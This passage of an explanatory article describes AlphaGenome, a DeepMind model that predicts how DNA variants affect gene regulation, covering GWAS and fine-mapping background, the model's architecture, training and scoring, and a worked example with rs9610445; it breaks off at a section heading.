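# AlphaGenome and the search for disease-causing variants in non-coding DNA

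## Non-coding DNA and the search for the variants behind disease

AlphaGenome is an artificial intelligence model that predicts how a change in a DNA sequence affects the way genes are controlled. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind described it in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, published in *Nature* on 28 January 2026. DeepMind and several outside scientists presented the model as a way to find the DNA differences behind heart disease, autoimmune disease, mental illness and cancer, and to point to targets for new drugs. Other researchers consider it useful but limited, and a few see little or no value in it. Geneticists have worked on the underlying problem for about two decades. They know thousands of places in the genome that affect the risk of common diseases, but at most of them nobody knows which DNA difference is responsible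 or what it does.

### Genes and the DNA that controls them

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion letters, which represent four chemical units (A, C, G and T). About 2 percent of it codes for proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026), the geneticist Lluís Montoliu pointed out that humans, mice and turbots all have roughly 20,000 genes, and said they differ so much because regulatory DNA turns the same genes on and off at different times and in different cells. Most of this regulatory DNA is in the other 98 percent, the non-coding DNA, among repetitive sequences and mobile elements that can copy themselves around the genome. Popular writers call the poorly understood part the "dark genome", and biologists dispute how much of it has a function.

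A gene is on when the cell is copying it into RNA, a molecule that serves as the template for a protein. Copying begins at the promoter, a stretch of DNA at the gene's start. How often it begins depends on transcription factors, proteins that each recognise a short pattern of letters (a motif) and raise or lower the gene's activity when they bind to it. Some motifs lie in the promoter and others in enhancers, which may be hundreds of thousands of letters away and work because the DNA folds and brings them next to the promoter. Promoters and enhancers are both regulatory elements. Changing one letter in a motif can make a transcription factor bind more tightly or more loosely, so that the cell makes more or less RNA from the gene even though the instructions for the protein are unchanged.

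Transcription factors also need access to the DNA, which winds around proteins to form chromatin, packed tightly in some stretches and open in others. Researchers often measure this chromatin accessibility with DNase I, an enzyme that cuts DNA where it is open. The ENCODE project, a long-running effort to map the working parts of the genome, catalogued about 3.6 million open sites in *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020). Only a small share of them are open in any one kind of cell. Maurano, Humbert and colleagues (2012), in *Systematic Localization of Common Disease-Associated Variation in Regulatory DNA*, mapped open sites in 349 cell and tissue samples. The sites covered about 2.1 percent of the genome in an average cell type and 42.2 percent across all the samples combined. An enhancer that is open in a white blood cell may be closed in heart muscle,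 so a variant inside it can affect one tissue but not the other.

The initial RNA copy of a gene contains long stretches, called introns, that play no part in making the protein. The cell cuts them out and joins the remaining pieces, called exons, in a process known as splicing. A variant in an intron is therefore non-coding even though it lies inside a gene. Short sequences mark where to cut. A variant that destroys one of them, or creates a new one, can make the cell skip an exon or keep part of an intron, which results in a faulty protein.

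### Strong variants, weak variants and tumours

A variant is a difference from the reference DNA sequence, the standard version that researchers compare against. The simplest kind, a single-nucleotide variant, changes one letter. People inherit most of their variants from their parents and carry them in every cell. A tumour also has mutations that its cells acquired during the patient's life, which researchers find by comparing the tumour's DNA with DNA from the patient's healthy tissue. There may be thousands of these mutations, of which a handful drive the cancer.

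In many rare inherited diseases, a single variant is enough to make a person ill, but it is hard to pick out from the millions of harmless differences in the patient's genome. Laboratories often end up with a "variant of uncertain significance", a label that still holds back the diagnosis of rare disease, according to *The Impact of Genomic Variation on Function (IGVF) Consortium* (2023). In common diseases such as asthma or coronary heart disease, hundreds or thousands of variants each shift the risk slightly, and many healthy people carry any given one. Linking such weak variants to a disease requires evidence from very large groups of people, because a single patient's genome is not enough.

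### From an association to a list of suspects

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, supplies that evidence. Researchers read variants across the genomes of people with and without a disease, often hundreds of thousands of people in all. For each variant, they test whether the number of copies a person carries (none, one or two) predicts the disease after adjustment for age, sex and ancestry. Because they run millions of tests, they require a very small p-value, typically below 5 × 10⁻⁸, as Wang and Huang (2022) explain in *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases*. The GWAS Catalog's *Changes to associations tsv download file* (2025) announced that the public collection had passed one million associations.

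An association between a variant and a disease does not show that the variant causes the disease, because people tend to inherit nearby variants together. When an egg or sperm cell forms, the two copies of each chromosome swap segments at a few points. A swap seldom falls between two variants that sit close together, so they tend to stay together for many generations. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. Stankey and Lee (2023), in *Translating non-coding genetic associations into a better understanding of immune-mediated disease*, describe a genome divided into blocks of tens to hundreds of thousands of letters that people usually inherit whole. The blocks made GWAS affordable, since a cheap test of a few variants reveals most of the others in the same block. They also make it hard to identify the causal variant, the one that itself changes the biology, because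 the variants correlated with it are associated with the disease too. Wang and Huang put the number of these non-causal variants at up to hundreds or thousands. The variant with the best p-value may be one of them, and the test may not include the causal variant at all.

Fine-mapping is the statistical attempt to sort out the suspects. In its simplest form it assumes that the location has exactly one causal variant and gives each candidate a Bayes factor: how many times better the data fit if that variant is the cause than if no variant there has any effect. The probability that variant *i* is causal is then its share of the total:

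P(*i*) = BF(*i*) ÷ [BF(1) + BF(2) + … + BF(*n*)]

Researchers rank the variants by this probability and add up the probabilities, starting with the highest, until the sum reaches a chosen level, usually 95 percent. The variants included in the sum form the credible set.

Suppose a GWAS of heart disease finds 40 correlated variants at one location, all of them past the significance threshold.

| Variant (invented) | Bayes factor, in millions | Probability of being causal | Running total |
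|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | 42% | 42% |
| B | 260 | 26% | 68% |
| C | 150 | 15% | 83% |
| D | 80 | 8% | 91% |
| E | 50 | 5% | 96% |
| The other 35 together | 40 | 4% | 100% |

Four variants have a combined probability of only 91 percent, so the credible set must include all five, A to E. Variant A has the strongest evidence, but its probability of being the cause is only 42 percent. More participants would help distinguish A from B only if some carried one variant without the other.

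The table also treats all 40 variants as equally likely before the study began. Fine-mapping can instead multiply each Bayes factor by a prior weight. If outside evidence made B ten times as likely a cause as any other variant, B's probability would rise from 26 to 78 percent and A's would fall from 42 to 13 percent. Wang and Huang describe methods that take such weights from chromatin measurements and, in one case, partly from neural network predictions. Supplying these weights is one way a model like AlphaGenome could contribute, though a confident prediction would shift the probabilities just as much if it were wrong.

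A location can have more than one causal variant. Li and Zhou (2025), in *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants*, give an example with five variants, two of them causal, in which a non-causal variant shows the strongest association because it is correlated with both causal ones. Newer methods therefore report several credible sets for one location, each with a high probability of containing at least one causal variant. Li and Zhou also warn that "causal" here has a statistical meaning, under the model's assumptions. Experiments are needed to establish that a variant affects a cell.

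In *Translational genomics of osteoarthritis in 1,962,069 individuals* (2025), one of the largest studies of any disease, the lists of candidate variants, called credible sets, held between 1 and 247 variants, with a mean of 23, and 75 of them contained only one. Siraj, Castro and colleagues, in *Functional dissection of complex and molecular trait variants at single nucleotide resolution* (2024), estimated that studies of several hundred thousand people can narrow only 10 to 20 percent of locations to a single variant. The backlog is large, with more than 1.4 million GWAS credible sets in Open Targets (2025), a public database for drug discovery.

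### Why the signals fall outside the coding sequence

In 2012, Maurano and colleagues reported that about 93 percent of GWAS variants lie in non-coding DNA. *Functional Annotation of GWAS Loci Using Public Transcriptome and Epigenome Datasets* (2026) similarly reports that well under 5 percent lie in protein-coding sequence. Fine-mapping also leaves mostly non-coding candidates. In *Genome-wide association study of asthma with high treatment burden and/or worse outcomes* (2026), 15 credible sets contained 344 candidates, of which two lay in exons and only one altered a protein.

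The 93 percent figure is weak evidence by itself, because about 98 percent of variants placed at random in the genome would also fall in non-coding DNA. The variants' locations within non-coding DNA are better evidence. Of the non-coding GWAS variants that Maurano and colleagues examined, 57.1 percent fell inside an open-chromatin site, and another 19.5 percent were perfectly correlated with a variant in a nearby site. Many of these overlaps must be due to chance, because the open sites from all the samples together cover so much of the genome, but the GWAS variants fell inside them 40 percent more often than ordinary variants did. The share inside open sites also rose to 69.8 percent among associations that an independent study had confirmed, and it should not be higher for more reliable associations if the overlap were due to chance.

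Natural selection plausibly explains the pattern. A variant that breaks a protein does so in every cell that makes it, and selection tends to keep such variants rare. A variant in an enhancer may change the amount of a protein only slightly, and only in one tissue. It can therefore become common without doing much harm, and GWAS detects common variants best.

### Four unknowns

When a signal lies in coding DNA, researchers usually know which gene is involved and often have a good guess about how the variant damages it. For a signal in non-coding DNA, they start without knowing which variant is causal, which gene it affects, whether it raises or lowers that gene's activity, or in which type of cell. Drug designers need to know the direction of the effect to decide whether to block the gene's product or boost it.

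The gene nearest to a non-coding variant is often not the one it affects. Maurano and colleagues found 419 open sites that held a GWAS variant and that opened and closed in step with a particular promoter within 500,000 letters. In 79 percent of these pairings, the promoter belonged to a gene other than the nearest one. The pairings are based on correlation across samples, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but physical evidence supports some of them. For example, a site holding a variant associated with platelet count touches the promoter of *JAK2*, a gene linked to blood disorders, even though the two are 222,000 letters apart along the DNA.

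Stankey, Bourges and colleagues (2024) worked through all four unknowns at one location on chromosome 21, in *A disease-associated gene desert directs macrophage inflammation through ETS2*. The location contains no protein-coding genes but affects the risk of five inflammatory diseases, including inflammatory bowel disease. Chemical marks on the chromatin revealed an enhancer that is active in monocytes and macrophages, two related kinds of immune cell. The enhancer contacted the most distant of three candidate genes, *ETS2*, about 290,000 letters away. When the team cut the enhancer out of human monocytes, *ETS2* activity no longer rose as it normally does during inflammation, while the other two genes were unaffected.

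The variant was harder to find, because fine-mapping could not separate seven correlated candidates. The team built short pieces of DNA carrying each version of each candidate, put them into macrophages and measured how much RNA each piece produced. Three candidates lay in the active part of the enhancer, but only rs2836882 had an effect. Its risk version raised activity, and a transcription factor called PU.1 bound that version more than four times as strongly as the other version. Stankey and colleagues counted fewer than ten locations with a known mechanism among the more than 240 linked to inflammatory bowel disease.

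### The older ways to an answer

The usual shortcut is to use expression quantitative trait loci, or eQTLs, which are variants associated with how active a gene is. Researchers take a tissue from several hundred donors, read each donor's DNA and measure the RNA from every gene. Then they test whether donors with more copies of a variant have more or less of a gene's RNA. If the pattern of these associations across a region of the genome matches the pattern for a disease, the same variant probably affects both the gene's activity and the disease risk. Geneticists call this colocalisation. A good match indicates which gene is involved and whether the risk variant raises or lowers its activity in the sampled tissue.

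Matching GWAS signals to eQTLs is much less good at identifying the causal variant. Linkage disequilibrium makes neighbouring variants hard to separate in eQTL studies, just as it does in GWAS, so the match is often between two groups of candidate variants. Stankey and Lee add that most of the available data come from whole blood or cell lines, and that even studies of specific immune cells have mostly used resting ones, which miss effects that appear only when a cell responds to infection. Standard eQTL analysis also tests one gene at a time, although a variant can affect several neighbouring genes together, as Lawrence, Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2026) stress in *Focus on single-gene effects limits discovery and interpretation of complex-trait-associated variants*.

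The approach still works in part when researchers study the right cells. In *Integrating multi-omic QTLs and predictive models reveals regulatory architectures* (2026), researchers measured RNA and chromatin accessibility in CD4+ T cells, a type of immune cell, from 362 donors. The measurements suggested a molecular explanation for 33 percent of immune-related GWAS locations, mostly through effects on chromatin. A deep learning model trained on accessibility data gave some insight into 4.7 percent.

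Laboratories can also test variants directly, with the method that Stankey and colleagues used on seven candidates. One large experiment, *Functional dissection of complex trait variants at single-nucleotide resolution* (2026), tested 221,412 variants in five cell types and found 13,121 that changed a gene's activity. According to the Broad Institute's *Scientists sharpen genetic maps to help pinpoint DNA changes* (2026), the experiment resolved about 20 percent of the regions studied. The test reads 200 letters at a time on a loop of DNA outside the chromosome, so it cannot detect effects that depend on distance or folding. In the 2024 version of the work, Siraj and colleagues compared likely causal variants with matched controls. Of the variants that changed activity in the test and lay in a known regulatory element, 83 percent were causal for complex traits, but these made up only a fifth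 of the causal variants.

Both methods are also limited in which variants they can test. An eQTL study needs enough donors who carry a variant, so it cannot assess a variant that occurs in a single family. For a laboratory test, someone must build the sequence and choose a cell to put it in. A model that works from the DNA sequence can make a prediction for any variant, including one not yet seen in a patient.

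## How AlphaGenome predicts what a variant does

AlphaGenome takes a stretch of DNA and predicts what laboratory instruments would record along it, such as how much RNA liver tissue makes from each position or where the chromatin is open. Geneticists call such a record, with a value for each position, a genome track. A program that predicts tracks from DNA sequence is called a sequence-to-function model. To study a variant, a researcher runs the model on the reference sequence, runs it again with the variant included, and compares the two sets of predicted tracks.

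### What goes in and what comes out

The input is a window of 1,048,576 letters, usually rounded to 1 million, with a label for human or mouse. The variant normally sits in the middle, so the window extends about half a million letters to each side. Avsec and colleagues chose this length to include distant enhancers. Of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer-gene pairs, 465 fall within 1 million letters.

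AlphaGenome outputs tracks of 11 types, with 5,930 tracks in total for human DNA or 1,128 for mouse DNA. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues gave the number of tracks of each type in their June 2025 preprint, *AlphaGenome*.

| Type of track | What it records | Human | Mouse | Letters per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-seq | How much RNA comes from each position | 667 | 173 | 1 |
| CAGE | Where RNA copies begin | 546 | 188 | 1 |
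| PRO-cap | Where RNA copies begin, caught during copying | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| DNase-seq | Open chromatin, found with DNase I | 305 | 67 | 1 |
| ATAC-seq | Open chromatin, found with another enzyme | 167 | 18 | 1 |
| Splice sites | Where introns can start and end | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Splice site usage | How often cells use each site | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Splice junctions | Which sites cells join, and how often | 734 | 180 | 1 |
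| Histone modifications | Chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around | 1,116 | 183 | 128 |
| Transcription factor binding | Where a particular factor sits on the DNA | 1,617 | 127 | 128 |
| Contact maps | Which stretches touch when the DNA folds | 28 | 8 | 2,048 |

Nearly every track is specific to one tissue, cell type or cell line, and a binding track is also specific to one transcription factor. There are 472 human tracks for chromatin accessibility but only 28 contact maps. A cell type that nobody measured for the training data has no track.

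### Length against detail

Researchers have built sequence-to-function models since the mid-2010s, but the earlier ones offered either a long window or fine detail. SpliceAI (2019), which predicts splice sites, gives a value for every letter but takes in at most 10,000 letters, so it misses distant enhancers. Enformer (2021), also from DeepMind, takes in about 200,000 letters but gives only one value for every 128. Borzoi (2025) takes in about 500,000 letters and gives one value for every 32, which is still too coarse to show exactly where a splice site is, because a splice site is a boundary between two adjacent letters.

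The obstacle was mostly the amount of computation. Enformer and its successors link distant positions with a transformer, a kind of neural network layer that compares every position with every other. One layer would need about 1.1 trillion comparisons for a sequence of 1 million letters if each letter had its own position, but about 67 million if each position covered 128 letters.

Researchers also had to choose between specialised and general models. SpliceAI covers only splicing, ChromBPNet only chromatin accessibility and Orca only DNA folding. Borzoi and Enformer cover several kinds of measurement, but general models could do worse than the specialists on tasks such as splicing, or leave out contact maps. It was hard to choose a model for a list of candidate variants, because researchers seldom know in advance whether a variant disturbs splicing, an enhancer or something else.

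### Inside the model

AlphaGenome processes fine detail and long-range relationships in DNA at different scales. It condenses the sequence, links distant parts of the condensed version, and then expands the result back to single DNA letters. It has about 450 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

The encoder, which condenses the sequence, consists of convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small filter along the sequence and produces a high value wherever the letters resemble the pattern the filter has learned. The first layer has 768 filters, each 15 letters wide, about as long as a transcription factor's motif. Later layers combine the matches into larger patterns, such as two motifs side by side. After each of seven stages, the encoder merges neighbouring positions in pairs and keeps the higher value. Seven halvings reduce 1,048,576 positions to 8,192, each describing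 128 letters with 1,536 numbers.

Convolutions connect only nearby letters. The nine transformer layers that follow let each of the 8,192 positions draw on all the others. For a position *i*, a layer gives every position *j* a weight, and the description of *i* then takes in information from *j* in proportion to that weight. Leaving aside a cap on extreme values, the weight is:

weight(*i*, *j*) = exp[*m*(*i*, *j*) + *b*(*i*, *j*)] ÷ the sum of the same expression over all positions

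Here *m* measures how well the two descriptions match, taking into account the distance between their positions, and *b* is an adjustment explained below. In this way, a position at a gene's promoter can take in information about an enhancer 300,000 letters away. The design makes such connections possible, but whether the trained model makes the right ones depends on what it learned from the data.

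The description so far is a one-dimensional row of positions along the DNA. Folding brings pairs of stretches into contact, so AlphaGenome also keeps a two-dimensional grid of 512 by 512 cells. Each cell describes the relation between two stretches of 2,048 letters each. The model updates the grid five times as it runs through the transformer layers, and predicts the contact maps from it. The grid also supplies the adjustment *b*, so the relations between stretches influence which positions exchange information.

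The last large part, the decoder, restores one position for every letter by doubling the number of positions in each of seven stages. Doubling alone cannot recover the detail lost when the encoder merged positions, so at each stage the decoder also adds a stored copy of the encoder's output at the same scale. Each letter then has a description that combines its exact surroundings with information from the rest of the window.

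For most tracks, the model then takes a weighted sum of the numbers at each position. All the tracks therefore share one description of the DNA and differ mainly in the final weights. Histone and binding tracks use a coarser version of this description, with one position per 128 letters. Splice junctions are an exception because each one links a donor site, where an intron starts, to an acceptor site, where it ends. For these, the model compares the description of each likely donor with that of each likely acceptor and predicts how often the cell joins them. Earlier splicing models such as SpliceAI scored the sites but did not predict the junctions.

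Training at single-letter detail takes a lot of memory. One full-length layer of the decoder holds about 800 million numbers, and the computer has to store many layers at once. Avsec and colleagues therefore cut each window into eight pieces of 131,072 letters and gave each piece to a separate processor core. (The *Nature* paper describes eight devices, while Google DeepMind's model card describes groups of four chips with two cores each.) Every core also receives 1,024 letters from the pieces on either side, so that filters near a cut have the surrounding sequence they need, and discards the overlap afterwards. The cores must exchange more data in the transformer layers, where any position may draw on any other, but by then the sequence is 128 times shorter.

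Training a single copy of AlphaGenome took four hours and half the compute used to train the original Enformer, according to *AlphaGenome*, DeepMind's announcement of the model (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025).

### Training on the reference genomes

The training data came from four public projects. ENCODE supplied most of the chromatin and binding measurements and part of the RNA data. More RNA data came from GTEx, which measured RNA in dozens of tissues from deceased donors. FANTOM5 supplied the CAGE tracks, and the 4D Nucleome project supplied the contact maps. For the ENCODE measurements, the team kept samples of untreated cells and left out experiments with serious quality warnings. They averaged experiments that covered the same tissue and type of measurement. For GTEx, they averaged all the donors for each tissue, which removes differences between individuals.

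Each training example pairs a window of the human or mouse reference genome with the tracks measured there. The model predicts the tracks, a formula called the loss measures the error, and the computer adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. For RNA and accessibility tracks, the loss for one eighth of a window is:

loss = (*P* − *T* ln *P*) ÷ *L* − 5 × Σ *tᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* ÷ *P*)

In this formula, *pᵢ* and *tᵢ* are the predicted and measured values at position *i*, *P* and *T* are their totals, and *L* is the number of positions. The first part is smallest when the predicted total equals the measured total, and the second is smallest when the predicted signal is in the right places. RNA tracks have another, lightly weighted term that penalises errors in a gene's predicted pattern across tissues. To vary the input, the team shifted each window at random by up to 1,024 letters and used the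 opposite DNA strand half the time.

This process uses no patient records or disease labels. In *AlphaGenome*, a commentary on the *Nature* paper, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) write that the data come mainly from reference cell lines and healthy tissues, and that this may limit how well the model captures disease-specific changes in gene control. Some of the cell lines came from tumours, but the model receives them as examples of how cells use DNA, with no labels for the mutations that made them cancerous. The model therefore predicts molecular effects, and a large predicted drop in a gene's RNA may cause a disease or have no effect on health.

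The training examples at this stage also contain no variants. Each species has one reference sequence, so no example shows the same location with and without a change. The model can instead learn from differences between places in the genome. A motif occurs at thousands of places, complete in some and with a letter altered in others. If the chromatin in T cells tends to be open around the complete copies and closed around the altered ones, the model can learn that the motif matters in T cells and apply this to a patient's variant that damages one copy. The prediction extrapolates from differences between places to differences between people, and only tests on real variants can show how well this works.

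The team used four-fold cross-validation to test accuracy on DNA outside the training data. They divided each genome into eight sections and trained four sets of models. Each set trained on six sections, with one of the remaining two used for tuning and the other for the final test. Because a window of 1 million letters can straddle two sections, the team dropped any test window that overlapped a training window. The published figures for track prediction come from these models, which were each trained on only part of the genome. The model that researchers download was trained on the whole genome, so no unseen section remains for testing its track predictions this way.

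### From 64 teachers to one student

Two copies of the model trained from different random starting values make somewhat different predictions. The differences matter most for variants, whose effect is often a small change in a large signal. Averaging the predictions of many copies, called an ensemble, reduces this noise but requires many runs for every variant.

Avsec and colleagues avoided the extra computation by using distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the predictions of others. They first trained 64 copies of the model on the whole genome as teachers. Then they trained a student of the same design on 64 graphics processors, each loaded with a different teacher. At every step, the student received 64 windows of DNA and adjusted its parameters to bring its predictions closer to the teachers'. Over 250,000 steps, which took about three days, its predictions approached the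 average of those from all 64 teachers.

For this stage they also altered the sequences. They replaced 4 percent of the letters with random ones, about 42,000 per window, and added an average of one insertion, deletion or inversion of up to 20 letters. Two people's DNA differs far less than this. No laboratory has measured these altered sequences, so the teachers' predictions were the only target. This helps, plausibly because the student trains on altered DNA, which it will later have to handle, and learns the teachers' average response to a change of letters. Averaging cancels the random errors of individual teachers, but the student still learns any error that all 64 share.

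The finished student scores a variant on all tracks in less than a second on one Nvidia H100 processor.

### Which parts of the design matter

Avsec and colleagues ran ablations to find out what each design choice contributed. In each one, they changed or removed one feature, retrained the model and measured what got worse. In most comparisons they trained four copies from different random starts, to separate real effects from chance.

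Longer DNA sequences improved accuracy both in training and in use. Models trained on windows of 32,000 letters or fewer did worse than the full version, even when the team later gave them 1 million letters. The full version lost accuracy steadily as the team shortened its input, though it often matched models trained specifically for the shorter length. A researcher who needs faster predictions can therefore run the same model on a smaller window, with some loss of accuracy.

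Single-letter detail mattered only for some predictions. Predictions of splicing and ATAC-seq tracks got worse as the training data became coarser, while those of histone marks and contact maps hardly changed, as expected for measurements that are already coarse. Variant scores were also fairly insensitive to resolution, because most of them add up the signal over an exon or a window of several hundred letters, which hides finer detail. These tests therefore support the long input window more strongly than the fine resolution, at least for judging variants outside splicing.

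A student model distilled from 64 teachers performed about as well as an average of four separately trained models, and sometimes better. Even a student with a single teacher beat that teacher on several variant tests. Averaging cannot explain that improvement, so the altered sequences probably account for some of the gain from distillation, and a direct test supports this. When the team left out the random mutations, the student's score for predicting whether an eQTL raises or lowers a gene's activity fell by 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scores on three other tests fell by only 0.01 to 0.015.

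The benefit of training on several data types depended on the task. A model trained on accessibility data alone predicted well which variants alter accessibility, but the full mixture was better for eQTLs. Leaving out any one group of measurements usually reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that the groups contain overlapping information about the DNA. When the team added groups one after another, expression and accessibility data produced most of the improvement in variant prediction, and later additions helped less and less. The wide range of outputs may help people interpret a variant more than it improves the accuracy of any single prediction.

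### Turning two predictions into a score

After running both versions of a sequence, a researcher has two predictions for each of thousands of tracks, and many tracks have a value at each of a million positions. AlphaGenome comes with 19 recommended methods for reducing the comparison to one number per track. Each method selects the relevant positions, combines the values there, and compares the altered sequence (ALT) with the reference (REF).

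For gene activity, the relevant positions are the gene's exons. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works*, the guide to the software, gives the formula:

score = log(mean ALT + 0.001) − log(mean REF + 0.001)

The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio, so the score measures relative change. A score of zero means no change, and a doubling and a halving give scores of the same size with opposite signs (0.69 and -0.69 if the logarithm is natural, as the guide's notation implies). The small constant keeps the ratio from becoming extremely large when a gene is almost silent. The model calculates a separate score for each gene wholly within the window, so one variant can have a strong effect on a distant gene and none on its neighbour.

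Chromatin scores work in the same way but use a window around the variant instead of a gene. The software adds up the predicted signal over 501 letters for accessibility and transcription factor binding, or 2,001 for histone marks, which spread more widely, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. For splicing it looks for the largest change at any site or junction in the gene. A combined splicing score adds three parts:

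splicing score = change in site probability + change in site usage + (change in junctions ÷ 5)

Dividing the junction part by 5 brings it down to the range of the other two, since it is a logarithm and can reach about 5. Splicing and contact-map scores have no sign. They measure how much the predictions change, and the user has to look at the tracks to see what changed.

Raw scores are hard to compare with each other. A value of 0.3 might be extraordinary for one track and routine for another. Avsec and colleagues therefore scored 348,126 common single-letter variants from chromosome 22, each with a frequency above 1 percent in at least one ancestral group, and recorded the distribution for every track and scoring method. A new variant's quantile score is its rank in that distribution. For scores with a sign, they stretch the rank *q*, which runs from 0 to 1, so that it runs from −1 to 1:

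quantile score = 2*q* − 1

A variant whose predicted increase exceeds that of 99 percent of common variants has a quantile score of 0.98, and one in the middle of the distribution has a score of 0. AlphaGenome's developers chose common variants for comparison because natural selection has probably removed many harmful variants from that group, so a score outside the group's usual range deserves attention.

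The quantile score measures how unusual a prediction is, though it is easy to misread as a probability. An unusual prediction can be wrong, and even a correct one can be for a harmless variant. The model also gives no estimate of how reliable each prediction is, which Avsec and colleagues list as a feature to add. Only the first AlphaGenome has quantile scores; according to Google DeepMind's *FAQs*, AlphaGenome 2 reports raw scores.

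### A worked example: rs9610445 and *APOL4*

Avsec and colleagues illustrate the procedure with rs9610445, a variant on chromosome 22 that changes an A to a C. It is a known eQTL. In the GTEx data, people with the C version have less RNA from the gene *APOL4* in the sigmoid colon, and fine-mapping estimates a probability of about 90 percent that the variant causes the difference.

The example code on Google DeepMind's model card uses the same variant. It takes 1,048,576 letters of the reference genome centered on the variant, predicts the RNA tracks with an A at that position and then with a C, and overlays the two. In the published analysis of the sigmoid colon, the signal over the exons of *APOL4* is much lower with the C, and the score is −1.52. With natural logarithms, this score means that the model predicts about 22 percent as much *APOL4* RNA from the C version as from the A version.

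The quantile score for rs9610445 is −1.00 when rounded to two decimals, which puts it among the roughly 0.25% of common variants with the largest predicted decreases. Yet the variant is common enough that GTEx includes some donors with two copies of one version and others with two copies of the other. A variant can therefore have a nearly extreme score for one gene in one tissue and still be widespread in the population.

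The observed effect in GTEx is −0.709. This figure and the prediction have different units, so the difference between them does not mean that the model overestimated the effect by a factor of two. The prediction is a log ratio between two sequences. The GTEx figure is the change per copy of the C, estimated by a regression across donors who carry no, one or two copies. Before the regression, GTEx converts the RNA measurements to a normalised scale, on which the size of an effect depends on the spread among donors. The same 50 percent drop could therefore yield a steeper slope for a gene that varies little between people than for one that varies a lot. According to the GTEx Portal, the size of such a slope has "no direct biological interpretation".

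The predicted and observed effects can be compared by sign, which is negative for both. Over many variants, one can also check whether those with larger predicted effects tend to have larger observed ones. Avsec and colleagues tested the model on eQTLs in this way, and noted in the preprint that the two values need not share a scale. To compare sizes, the observed effect would have to be a ratio as well. In *Quantifying the regulatory effect size of cis-acting genetic variation using allelic fold change*, Lappalainen (2017) proposed a suitable measure, the logarithm of the ratio between the RNA from the gene copy with the variant and the RNA from the copy without it. GTEx reports this measure in base-2 logarithms. On that scale, the prediction for *APOL4* would be about −2.2.

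Researchers can't tell from the score alone why the drop occurs. The variant might weaken a promoter or an enhancer, or it might do something else. To look for the reason, they use in silico mutagenesis, which means changing each letter of a sequence in the computer and recording how the prediction changes. At each position, they substitute each of the three other letters, score each substitution as if it were a variant, and average the scores. They then reverse the sign of the average to get the original letter's contribution. Suppose the original letter is a G, and replacing it with A, C or T gives scores of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5. The average is −1.2, so the G contributes +1.2 to the gene's predicted activity. If the substitutions at the next position score 0.1, −0.1 and 0, the original letter there contributes nothing. Neighbouring letters with high contributions often form a motif that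 a biologist can recognise.

For rs9610445, the team did this over 20 letters around the variant, first in the sequence with the A and then in the one with the C. That takes 60 substitutions for each version, or about two minutes of computing at most. The comparison suggested that the C disrupts what looks like a splice donor motif, the signal for the start of an intron. If so, the cell fails to cut the RNA in the usual place, produces a faulty version, and ends up with less *APOL4* RNA, even though the variant doesn't affect the promoter or enhancers. The variant's known association with splicing in the GTEx data makes this explanation more credible.

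In silico mutagenesis, however, shows only what the model has learned. If AlphaGenome had learned the wrong pattern for a donor site, the analysis would display that pattern just as clearly. Avsec and colleagues also chose this variant as an illustration, so its success does not indicate how often the method succeeds. The analysis is useful because it makes the prediction specific enough to test. A laboratory can check the *APOL4* RNA of people with the C version for a missed cut at that exact place.

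### Release

DeepMind announced AlphaGenome on 25 June 2025 with the preprint and an API, which let researchers send sequences to DeepMind's computers and receive predictions, free for non-commercial research. The *Nature* paper followed on 28 January 2026. The same day, DeepMind released the model's weights (its trained parameters) so that researchers could run it on their own machines and retrain it on their own data. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026) reported that, by DeepMind's count, more than 3,000 scientists had used the API by then and were sending about a million requests a day.

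AlphaGenome's code is open source, so anyone may reuse it, but only non-commercial organisations may use the weights. The same restriction applies to retrained versions and to new models trained on AlphaGenome's predictions. DeepMind also published the training data except for the GTEx tissues, which it left out for licensing reasons. Companies can now get access through Google Cloud. For everyone else, DeepMind's terms prohibit using the API's predictions in clinical decisions.

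## The case for AlphaGenome as a finder of disease-causing variants

When the *Nature* paper appeared, DeepMind's scientists told journalists that AlphaGenome could help find the causes of disease in non-coding DNA and point to treatments. Natasha Latysheva, a research engineer on the project, made the most specific claims, in The Independent's *Google unveils AI that can predict how DNA mutations cause disease*. She said that researchers studying common diseases would combine large association studies with AlphaGenome's predictions to "better pinpoint the genes and the cell types" involved, which might reveal drug targets. In cancer, she said, the model could help separate the few mutations that drive a tumour from the rest. She also suggested using it to look for the causes of rare diseases and to design DNA for gene therapy, such as a sequence that activates a gene in nerve cells but not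 in muscle.

These claims are about narrowing a search. In Scientific American's *Google DeepMind unleashes new AI to investigate DNA's 'dark matter'*, Žiga Avsec, who leads DeepMind's genomics work, said that predicting disease from a genome is extremely hard and that "this model is not able to magically predict that". In the June 2025 announcement, Avsec and colleagues considered the model especially suitable for rare variants with large effects, such as those behind single-gene disorders. Most variants that contribute to heart disease or asthma are common and have small effects, so DeepMind did not expect its model to do best on the diseases that affect the most people.

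BBC journalist Gallagher wrote in *AI model from Google's DeepMind reads recipe for life in DNA* that AlphaGenome could help explain why small DNA differences raise the risk of high blood pressure, dementia and obesity. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president for science, told The Independent that academic users were already applying it to neurodegenerative diseases, infectious diseases and cancer. Kohli said they had made about a million requests in total, while SiliconANGLE reported a much higher figure of a million a day.

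The same general claim applies to heart disease, autoimmune disease and mental illness, because their GWAS signals also lie mostly in non-coding DNA. The main text of the *Nature* paper has no separate result for any of the three. The most closely related evidence it includes is a test on variants that alter chromatin in cardiac smooth muscle cells and some examples of splicing variants from people with autism.

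### The outside supporters

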